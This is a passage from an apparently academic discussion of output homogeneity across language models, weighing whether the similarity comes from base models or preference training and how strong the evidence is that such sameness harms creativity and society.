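The cause of the similarity between models is unsettled. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces it to base models. If so, companies that skipped preference training would still get similar models, perhaps because the models learn from much the same public text. This is consistent with the drop in OLMo-2-7B's diversity, because a model can start out similar to its competitors and then become more repetitive with further training.

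It is harder to show that this sameness harms society than to show that it exists. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on people. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Yang and colleagues cite, stories written with help from AI were rated more creative but were more similar to one another.

Several objections weaken the argument without refuting it. Shypula and colleagues note that even where models fail to reflect the variety of whole populations, the effect on their ability to produce varied, useful outputs is unclear. Sameness also seems to be partly a default, since Jain and colleagues got far more varied answers by telling models what should differ, but most people probably don't add such instructions. Models should also be compared with what people would have read or written without them. Someone who would have copied the first result of a web search may lose no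 variety by asking a chatbot, while a community of fan fiction writers has much more to lose. Studies that compare models only with one another can't distinguish these cases.
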